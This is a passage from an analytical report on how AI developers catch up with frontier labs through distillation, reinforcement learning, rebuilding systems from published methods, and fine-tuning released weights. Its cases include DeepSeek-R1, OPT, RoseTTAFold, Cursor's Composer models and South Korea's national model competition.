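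The team also trained a student on all 59,029 examples and found no substantial gain over the selected thousand. The AIME result is limited evidence for this, because the test had only 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one.

A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), disputes another claim in the s1 paper, that s1 reproduced o1's characteristic improvement with longer thinking. It found that models show this pattern whether or not they have been trained on a reasoning model's traces, mainly because cutting a model's reasoning short lowers its score. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that s1 acquired whatever makes o1 work, though this does not affect the gains in s1's test scores.

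If the activation hypothesis is right, the student owes most of its ability to its base model. But a base model trained on the recent internet may have learned from the leaders' models before anyone deliberately distils them into it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. This makes it hard to say what a model could do without copying.

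### When distillation beats ordinary training

The experiments described so far applied distillation to finished base models. A developer can also use it during pre-training, as Google did for its Gemma and Gemini families. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this use at Apple in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense.

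The study measures success by cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In ordinary training, the loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other constants are positive, and researchers estimate them from many training runs. More data shrinks the term B/D^β towards zero but leaves A/N^α unchanged, so a model of a given size cannot reach a loss below E + (A/N^α)^γ, however much data it is trained on.

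Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is faster than ordinary training but cannot achieve a lower loss when both have enough data and compute. A distilled model is better than an ordinary one trained with the same resources only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student model.

Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student does better to train the student in the ordinary way. A follower who copies a leader doesn't have to train a teacher, because the leader has already paid for one.

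A follower does not always do best by learning from the strongest model available, because a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. This effect is known as the *capacity gap*. Busbridge and colleagues found that as teachers improved, students matched the teachers' probabilities less and less closely. Up to a point, the students still got better at predicting real text because they were imitating a better model, but beyond that point their predictions got worse.

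*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. The Apple team attributes the gap more broadly to a difference in learning capacity, meaning the range of patterns a model can represent and how well training can find them. Size is one cause of that difference. A strong teacher's probabilities differ between similar contexts that a small student cannot distinguish, so the student cannot reproduce those differences.

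A follower could work around the capacity gap by choosing a weaker teacher or training a larger student. Only a larger student would bring the follower closer to the frontier, and it requires the large base model that many followers hoped to avoid paying for. It is uncertain how much compute distillation would save them, because the Apple experiments used ordinary web text and small models, and customers of closed models don't normally see the full probabilities that Apple's students learned from.

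### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A follower that already has a base model can train it on its own attempts by reinforcement learning (RL), without a teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more than 10,000 steps of RL in mathematics, programming and science gave scores of 47.0 on AIME, 91.6 on MATH-500 and 55.0 on GPQA. The student trained on R1's traces scored 72.6, 94.3 and 62.1. The RL run doesn't seem to have been poor, since its scores were close to those of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.

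DeepSeek's RL algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain why a teacher is so useful. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. Attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, and training makes it more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If all 16 attempts fail and earn the same reward, none is better than the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 per cent, so nearly all the compute spent on that problem is wasted. A teacher's trace avoids this by showing the student a complete solution from the start.

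Larger base models succeed on their own more often, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while its models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. One small model, the mathematics specialist Qwen2-Math-7B, was an exception. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME after RL, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned conventionally. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 existed, so it could not have learned from the traces of reasoning models. RL can evidently produce such reasoning without a teacher model, though less efficiently.

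The comparison at 32 billion parameters also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Turning V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $294,000, and pre-training cost far more. R1-Zero, which was trained without a teacher's traces, solved more AIME problems than any of the distilled students. The results favour distillation for a follower with a small model and access to a strong one, but they don't show that it is better than RL for a developer who can afford to run RL on a very large model.

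Does distillation also give a model abilities that RL would not? *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tried to answer this with a measure called *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt usually fails on its first, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). RL might raise the chance per attempt to 50 per cent, which would be a huge practical improvement but make little difference to pass@256. Pass@k at large k therefore shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all, however unreliably. By this measure, the study found that RL-trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. DeepSeek's distilled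 7-billion-parameter student, however, did better than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k, which the study attributes to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

Researchers have questioned both the measure and the conclusion. One problem is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that reach more favourable conclusions about RL when they judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and others in which longer and more carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. It argues that RL can go beyond the base model if developers match training problems to the limits of what each model can already solve. That would address the weakness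 of GRPO described above, since problems at the edge of a model's ability produce at least some successes.

These replies mostly defend RL rather than dispute the finding about distillation. Researchers disagree, however, about what the student gains. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the added capability to new knowledge from the teacher, not to new patterns of reasoning. If so, traces that only demonstrate a careful style of working would make a student more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. The question remains open because the original result rests on a single distilled model. But the claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base model's abilities now looks too strong.

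### Broad ability and the teacher's ceiling

DeepSeek and the s1 team could both read their teachers' reasoning in full. A leader can withhold that reasoning and sell only the answers, which would leave a follower closer to the position of Gudibande and colleagues, who had only ChatGPT's finished replies. We can't tell from the published scores of the R1 and s1 students how much of the gain would remain without the reasoning.

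These experiments also provide little evidence about broad ability. DeepSeek tested its students on mathematics, science questions and programming puzzles, where an answer is right or wrong and a developer can select good training examples automatically. Selecting them is much harder for an essay, a legal strategy or a month of work on a large program. DeepSeek had trouble with such tasks even when training the teacher, R1, and a student can't learn from R1 a skill that R1 lacks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reliable rewards for writing are difficult to construct, and that slow evaluation had limited the use of RL in software engineering, where R1 was not much better than its predecessor.

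Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's capabilities set a rough upper limit on what a student could achieve, and none of DeepSeek's six students matched their teacher, R1, on any of the reported tests. In the Apple experiments, however, some students had a lower loss than their teachers. The teacher in that study could be smaller than the student, and a large student with plenty of data has advantages of its own. That result is little help to a follower whose teacher is the best and perhaps largest model in the world.

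A student model may also surpass its teacher if it trains only on the teacher's correct answers. R1 solves 79.8 per cent of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts it solves 90 per cent at least once. If a developer sampled 64 solutions to each of a set of similar problems and kept the correct ones, the resulting training set would be better than R1's typical work, and a student trained on it might become more reliable than R1. The improvement would come from the answer key, which the developer must supply, much as it would for RL. But R1 failed on three of the 30 AIME problems in all 64 attempts, and for problems like those the student would have no correct solution to copy.

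## Rebuilding leading systems from published methods

A follower that can't access a leader's model, or doesn't want to be limited by it, can try to rebuild the system from what the leader has disclosed. Several teams have done this with well-known systems. How useful the rebuilding was depended on what was public, how long the work took, how much compute it needed and how close the result came to the original.

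### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. The paper gave the network's design, the training process and the hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training, such as how far each step may change the weights. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next, using public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts.

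Within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, though it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Some of its researchers had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, so OpenAI's paper explains only part of DeepMind's speed. Meta was the first to finish a deliberate copy, OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

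Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that they kept most of GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. The model's error still shot up at times, and the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with smaller steps. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Hardware failures in their cluster of 992 Nvidia A100 chips forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. A follower can't learn how to handle such problems from a list of settings, but Meta also published its logbook, so later teams could at least learn from its experience.

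Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. (Other estimates for GPT-3 are lower; Pilz and colleagues give $4.6 million.) Cottier attributes most of the difference to better chips. The A100 cost about as much to rent as the older V100 that OpenAI used, and could be up to six times more efficient. OpenAI could have bought the same chips in 2022, so the lower price is a poor measure of what Meta gained by copying.

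The main obstacle for most followers was getting compute, followed by finding people who had trained large models before. Data and algorithms were much less of a problem. Compute and experience are partly interchangeable. Rethink Priorities estimates that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it.

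Cottier guesses that OpenAI's paper saved a follower about 8 per cent of the total compute by publishing the hyperparameters, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 20 per cent. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by perhaps two weeks and EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that also tried to copy GPT-3, by about two months. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they didn't know that such a large model would be so useful or that the benefits of scale were so predictable. Cottier thinks that without OpenAI's publications, someone else would have taken about six months, and possibly anywhere from one to 18, to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them. These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and he describes much of his data as highly uncertain.

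Whether Meta succeeded is also debatable. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks, but did worse on average when the prompt included worked examples. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published results on one of the tasks even when they ran OpenAI's own model, so some of the difference may come from how the two teams ran their tests. Cottier originally counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because its average score on 14 tests was only about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's, but later wrote that he probably wouldn't do so again. By that stricter standard, no one had publicly replicated GPT-3 after two years, although DeepMind had surpassed it in seven months.

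### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind disclosed much less about AlphaFold 2 when it presented the system in late 2020 at CASP14, a round of a biennial contest in predicting protein structures. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that outsiders knew from the conference:

- The network starts from the raw sequences of related proteins, without first reducing them to statistics.
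- It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer, to relate distant parts of a protein.
- Two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts, repeatedly exchange information.
- A further network refines the positions of the atoms directly.
- Training adjusts the whole system together, from the final structure back to the input.

Baek and colleagues did not know how DeepMind had put these ideas together, so they tried many combinations. They first built a two-track network that clearly beat their own earlier system. Then they added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 processes only after it has finished with the other two. The resulting system, RoseTTAFold, therefore differs in design from AlphaFold 2.

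RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 on TM-score, a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. It trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly half the compute used to train AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suspect that hardware explains part of the gap in accuracy. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used fragments totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold made its predictions in one pass.

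The team's laboratory had come second to DeepMind at CASP14. A group without that experience would probably have benefited less from the same five ideas.

DeepMind published the full method on the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so others could now rebuild AlphaFold 2 itself. The OpenFold project wrote its own training code, and *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes a simulation of the full training procedure on 44 A100 chips. AlphaFold 2 learns partly from its own predictions. An early version predicts the structures of many proteins, and these predictions become training data for the final version. Training that early version was too expensive for the OpenFold researchers, so even with the full method published, they still needed DeepMind's released weights to make predictions for 270,000 proteins.

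They also found that the network can reach as much as 90 per cent of its final accuracy in less than 3 per cent of the training time. A follower with little compute can therefore get fairly close to such a system, but would need far more compute to match its final accuracy.

DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but restricted access to the system and ruled out commercial use. Boltz-1, a fully open system using the same main ideas, followed that November. According to the MIT Jameel Clinic, where the project was based, a team of doctoral students built it in four months. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues claim in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2025) that it is as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

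That claim seems too strong for some of the hardest problems. The bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI notes in a training course that even Boltz-2, an improved successor, is somewhat behind AlphaFold 3, particularly in predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9 per cent of antibody cases, well ahead of the other models. Antibodies matter a great deal in drug development, so users who need these predictions would not regard the two systems as equivalent.

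### OpenAI's o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm or the training problems, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other clues: an earlier OpenAI paper on process rewards, which score each step of a solution separately, and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was also publishing research on how to use extra compute when a model answers.

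DeepSeek still had to work out what to reward, which algorithm to use and how strong the base model had to be. At least one of the clues was unhelpful. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team tried process rewards and a search through partial solutions, similar to the search Go programs use, but neither worked at scale. Rewarding correct final answers worked, given a base model as strong as V3, which DeepSeek had just finished.

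R1 appeared in January 2025, about four months after o1. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a commentary written within days of the release, guesses that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI announced o1. It judges R1 a capable reasoning model but slightly worse than o1 overall. Cloutier and colleagues combined several reasoning tests into one score and found that R1 initially trailed o1 by 12.1 points. A revised R1 closed that gap in May 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, which makes the lag eight and a half months instead of four.

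R1 seems to have taken much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. If so, the tenfold difference is mainly between the base models, GPT-4o and V3, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how much either company spent on learning to train a reasoning model.

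The famous "$6 million" figure has a similar problem, since it covers only V3's final training run (2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million). Training R1 added about $294,000, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cited in the same early commentary, guessed that developing R1 from V3 might have cost as much as $10 million. If he was right, the published figure for R1 covers about 3 per cent of that development cost.

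R1 was also not purely a reconstruction from published methods, because V3 had learned from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

### Reusing a published design

DeepSeek published the weights and detailed reports for both V3 and R1, and competitors soon adopted the design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has the same number of layers as V3 and uses two of its main components. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier text. DeepSeek's version of a mixture of experts passes each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. After its own experiments, Moonshot increased the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads to 64.

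Moonshot avoided much of the search for a good architecture by using the published design, but it still had to collect data and pre-train a model with a trillion parameters.

Software spreads in the same way. Meta's team and EleutherAI both built on Megatron-LM, a code library that Nvidia had released for training large models. Even if a leader keeps its model closed, rebuilding it becomes easier as other developers publish tools, datasets and smaller models, a process Rethink Priorities calls a "diffusion cascade". A leader can slow followers down by keeping its own methods secret, but it can't control what they share with each other.

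### How much searching followers still do

If copying shortens the search, followers should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this with figures that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong. They estimated the training compute of each released model, converted it into dollars by assuming rental prices and chip efficiency, and compared the result with the companies' total spending on compute for research and development. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

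| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Zhipu AI looks much like OpenAI. Even the MiniMax result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12 per cent, although that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. They also point out that "everything else" includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments.

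The shares may be the wrong measure, because a follower that saves money by copying may spend it on new experiments, which would leave its share unchanged. In dollars, OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Zhipu AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax on compute outside its final runs. The two followers clearly did not repeat OpenAI's whole search. Copying could explain part of the difference in spending, but so could their smaller models and narrower research.

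DeepSeek has not disclosed its total spending. Its final runs for V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million together. If they made up 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of its R&D compute, all of that compute would have cost roughly $26 million to $61 million. This range is only an illustration, but it gives a better idea of what a company needs to repeat DeepSeek's achievement than the cost of the final runs does.

Rebuilding also takes time, even when a follower knows exactly what to do. Epoch AI notes that a new training run might last three months, during which the leader keeps improving.

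The known cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because teams that fail rarely write about it. EleutherAI works in public, so we know that by 2022 its attempt to copy GPT-3 had produced only a 20-billion-parameter model that performed significantly worse. A company that failed to copy o1 would have had little reason to announce it. The successful teams were also unusually well prepared. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, the only publicly known models like GPT-3 came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or governments.

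Secrecy can also hide fast successes. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, the four months between o1 and R1 were slow for a company near the frontier, though most developers could not have built such a model at all.

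## Building on released model weights

A follower that downloads a model's weights starts with a working system. What it can add depends mainly on its own chips, data and engineers.

### What a download allows

The simplest use of a downloaded model is to run it. The user's data then stays on machines the user chooses, and the developer cannot cut off access. But large models still need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte of memory, or 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. FuneralAI, a Chinese blog about the AI industry, describes hobbyists running a much smaller model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, on consumer graphics cards.

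Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned Qwen model to summarise customer-support cases, and a customised Qwen assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with its guests and hosts a day. These details come from a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees found that Airbnb had not paid any Chinese developer.

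A follower with more compute can continue the pre-training, usually on text from one field. This can add knowledge, which fine-tuning on a small set of examples mostly cannot. The follower can also reuse one component in its own model, or use the downloaded model as a teacher. With the weights, it can compute the teacher's full output probabilities and train its own model to match them, which is distillation in the strict sense.

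Building on Chinese weights has become very common. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were built on Chinese models. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, came out that month. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek had also used for one of its student models.

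### A coding model built on Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Its announcement did not mention that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When this came out, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

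Cursor then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), an unusually detailed account of what it had added. The team compared possible base models, partly by how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5. They then continued its pre-training on a large dataset made up mostly of code.

To check that this step was useful, they ran a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave three copies different amounts of extra pre-training and then the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

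The team then trained Composer 2 by RL on coding tasks that closely imitate real sessions with Cursor's product. They started from a published method, DeepSeek's GRPO, but had to adapt it. GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose one attempt at a problem is wrong and earns a reward of 0, and another is right and earns 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If two attempts at another problem are both correct but earn 1.00 and 1.02 because of a slight difference in style, the standard deviation is only 0.01 and the advantages are again −1 and +1. The model would learn as strongly from the trivial difference as from the important one, so Cursor left out the division.

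Cursor also had to supply most of the training system, which doesn't come with downloaded weights. Cursor runs the model's attempts on a platform that can manage hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual computers per cluster, and it keeps a separate copy of its product's servers so that the model can practise with the real tools. Its engineers wrote their own low-level code for Nvidia's latest chips and found that a faster, approximate form of division in one part of the calculation made training break down after about a hundred steps.

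The table gives success rates in per cent, mostly measured with Cursor's own software. (The Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.6 comes from a public leaderboard.)

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

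Composer 2 improved most over its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which most resembles the training tasks. It gained 14 points on Terminal-Bench and about 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, and by that figure Composer 2 barely improved on its base. The results are good evidence that a follower can bring a downloaded model close to the leaders in the kind of work it trains the model to do. They provide little evidence about other kinds of work, because Cursor specialised the model in coding.

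The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Cursor found that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during training, which suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve some new problems.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. For some of them, Cursor had a model delete a feature from a working program, then trained Composer to restore it, using the program's existing tests to check the result. Cursor also used a kind of strict distillation in which the model teaches itself. In a task with hundreds of steps, one mistaken step barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, records how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, according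 to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Both versions use the same Kimi K2.5 weights, although Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 about a month before Composer 2.5. A follower that switches to a newer base model has to repeat its added training, because the changes it made to the old weights fit only those weights. It can reuse its data, tasks and software.

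According to *Model Drop*, in the newsletter Handy AI, 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute budget went to Cursor's own training. If that budget includes Moonshot's pre-training, starting from Moonshot's downloaded weights saved Cursor only about 15 per cent of the total compute, though Cursor also avoided the risk and delay of pre-training a trillion-parameter model for the first time.

The Kimi weights had given Cursor a competitive product within months, but Cursor decided to train its next base model from scratch, and for that it needed a partner with far more chips. Cursor was already "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a partnership with SpaceX, whose AI division, SpaceXAI, owns some of the world's largest data centres. Together they began training a much larger model with ten times the total compute. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026.

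### South Korea's competition for a national model

South Korea's government wanted to avoid this kind of reliance on foreign models from the start. In June 2025 it announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, according to SemiAnalysis. Five teams entered, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. The Ministry of Science and ICT required them to carry out everything from model design to pre-training, Digital Today reports, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify.

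In early January 2026, critics found that Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The component was a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside text. The critics had compared the weights of the two encoders by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two sets of weights written as long lists of numbers. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, and usually close to 0 for large sets of weights from separate training runs. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) gives a figure of 99.51 per cent for Naver's encoder and Qwen's, which Naver acknowledged it had used.

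The ministry's "from scratch" rule let teams use open-source designs, but they had to clear the weights and retrain them on their own data, The Asia Business Daily reports. Naver had used Qwen's encoder weights unchanged. It replied that it had its own encoder and that Qwen's played only a minimal part in the project, but the ministry did not consider the explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun.

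On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver was one of four teams that passed on performance, but it failed on originality, according to VentureSquare. Evaluators had also raised concerns about Upstage, which nevertheless advanced. The ministry offered the vacant place to a new team, and Naver declined to apply again.

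The decision shows that the ministry valued independence enough to lose a strong competitor over one part of a model. It is little evidence of whether Naver could have trained its own encoder. Excluding a good component that anyone may legally use is defensible if the aim is to be able to make the next model without foreign help, but harder to justify if the aim is the best possible model for Korean users.

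Motif Technologies took the vacant place and entered Motif 3, a model for which it had developed its own architecture and low-level software. In the second evaluation, on 18 August, Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance on difficult tests. Motif was eliminated, although this was the highest score of the four remaining teams.

The South Korean daily 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo), in *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*, explains how this happened. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the rest came from expert reviewers and users. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done worse than its rivals on usability and practical application. No more than 5 points separated first and last place in any category.

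LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. The ministry planned to pick the final two teams in early 2027, but Ryu said it might redesign the whole programme. The government would then try to give Korean developers enough support to compete with frontier companies, instead of selecting a few winners. He promised details once the budget was settled.

### How close developers with their own base models came

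By one measure, South Korea moved closer to the frontier between the two evaluations. Yi (이) reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the best Korean model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in January, against 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In August, Motif 3 scored 47, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gap had shrunk from 19 points to 16, although part of the improvement came from a team that had joined between the evaluations. Motif 3 also scored below GPT-5.2's January result, so if the index's tests stayed the same, the Korean lag was more than seven months.

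Motif 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models, so a Korean company that only wanted the highest score could have downloaded a better model. The programme paid for experience in training such models, using relatively little compute. The government planned to give each remaining team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at a cost of about 40 billion won per team for six months. Cursor's partner SpaceXAI has the equivalent of a million H100 chips in one data centre. Even if a B200 does the work of two or three H100s, that data centre has several hundred times as much compute as the government planned to give each team, though the Korean companies may have other chips of their own.

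The French company Mistral also trains its own base models. Its Large 3 came close to the best open models in December 2025 according to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meinhardt and colleagues list a rating of 1429 for Large 3 and 1442 for the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Under the rating formula, a 13-point difference means that users would prefer GLM-4.6 about 52 per cent of the time:

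1 / (1 + 10^(−13/400)) ≈ 0.52

On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Large 3 scored 40, compared with 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Part of this gap comes from Kimi's long reasoning before it answers, but even the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1 scored 47. Like the early imitation models, Large 3 looked closer to the leaders in users' votes than on harder tests.

By August 2026 all four Korean entries were ahead of the main European and Canadian models on the index, according to Segye Ilbo. That comparison came before Mistral released Large 4 in October. Switzerland's Apertus, which public research institutions trained from scratch, has at most 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the 750 billion in LG's entry. Its developers published their data and code as well as the weights, so it is more useful for learning how to train a model than for getting frontier performance.

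### Depending on the next release

Nobody can take back weights that a follower has already downloaded. But the supplier decides whether to release the next model, and a follower stuck with an old base model falls further behind as the leaders improve.

Suppliers change their release policies. Meta's Llama models were once the usual starting point for other developers, but Meta has moved away from releasing its best models openly. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models people compared with the frontier over the previous year had come from China. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed, although FuneralAI treats the more recent Qwen 3.8 Max as an open model. The Chinese company Baidu moved in the opposite direction, releasing the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 after its chief executive had been a prominent defender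 of closed models.

A supplier can also change the licence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research and that DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. Alibaba later chose much more permissive terms for Qwen3, as did DeepSeek for R1. The trend has favoured followers, but the companies are not obliged to continue it.

The follower's own government may object to the supplier, too. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees, which published their report on 20 November 2026, that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". A US order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the committees want a similar ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. By contrast,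 the Indian AI company Sarvam was starting to sell Chinese models while Cursor considered dropping them, according to Constantin (2026), *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

Competition between suppliers makes it less risky to depend on any one of them. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, came from five different Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. All five had open weights. Nvidia and Thinking Machines offer American alternatives. If one supplier stops releasing its models, a follower can move to another, though it must repeat its own training on the new base.

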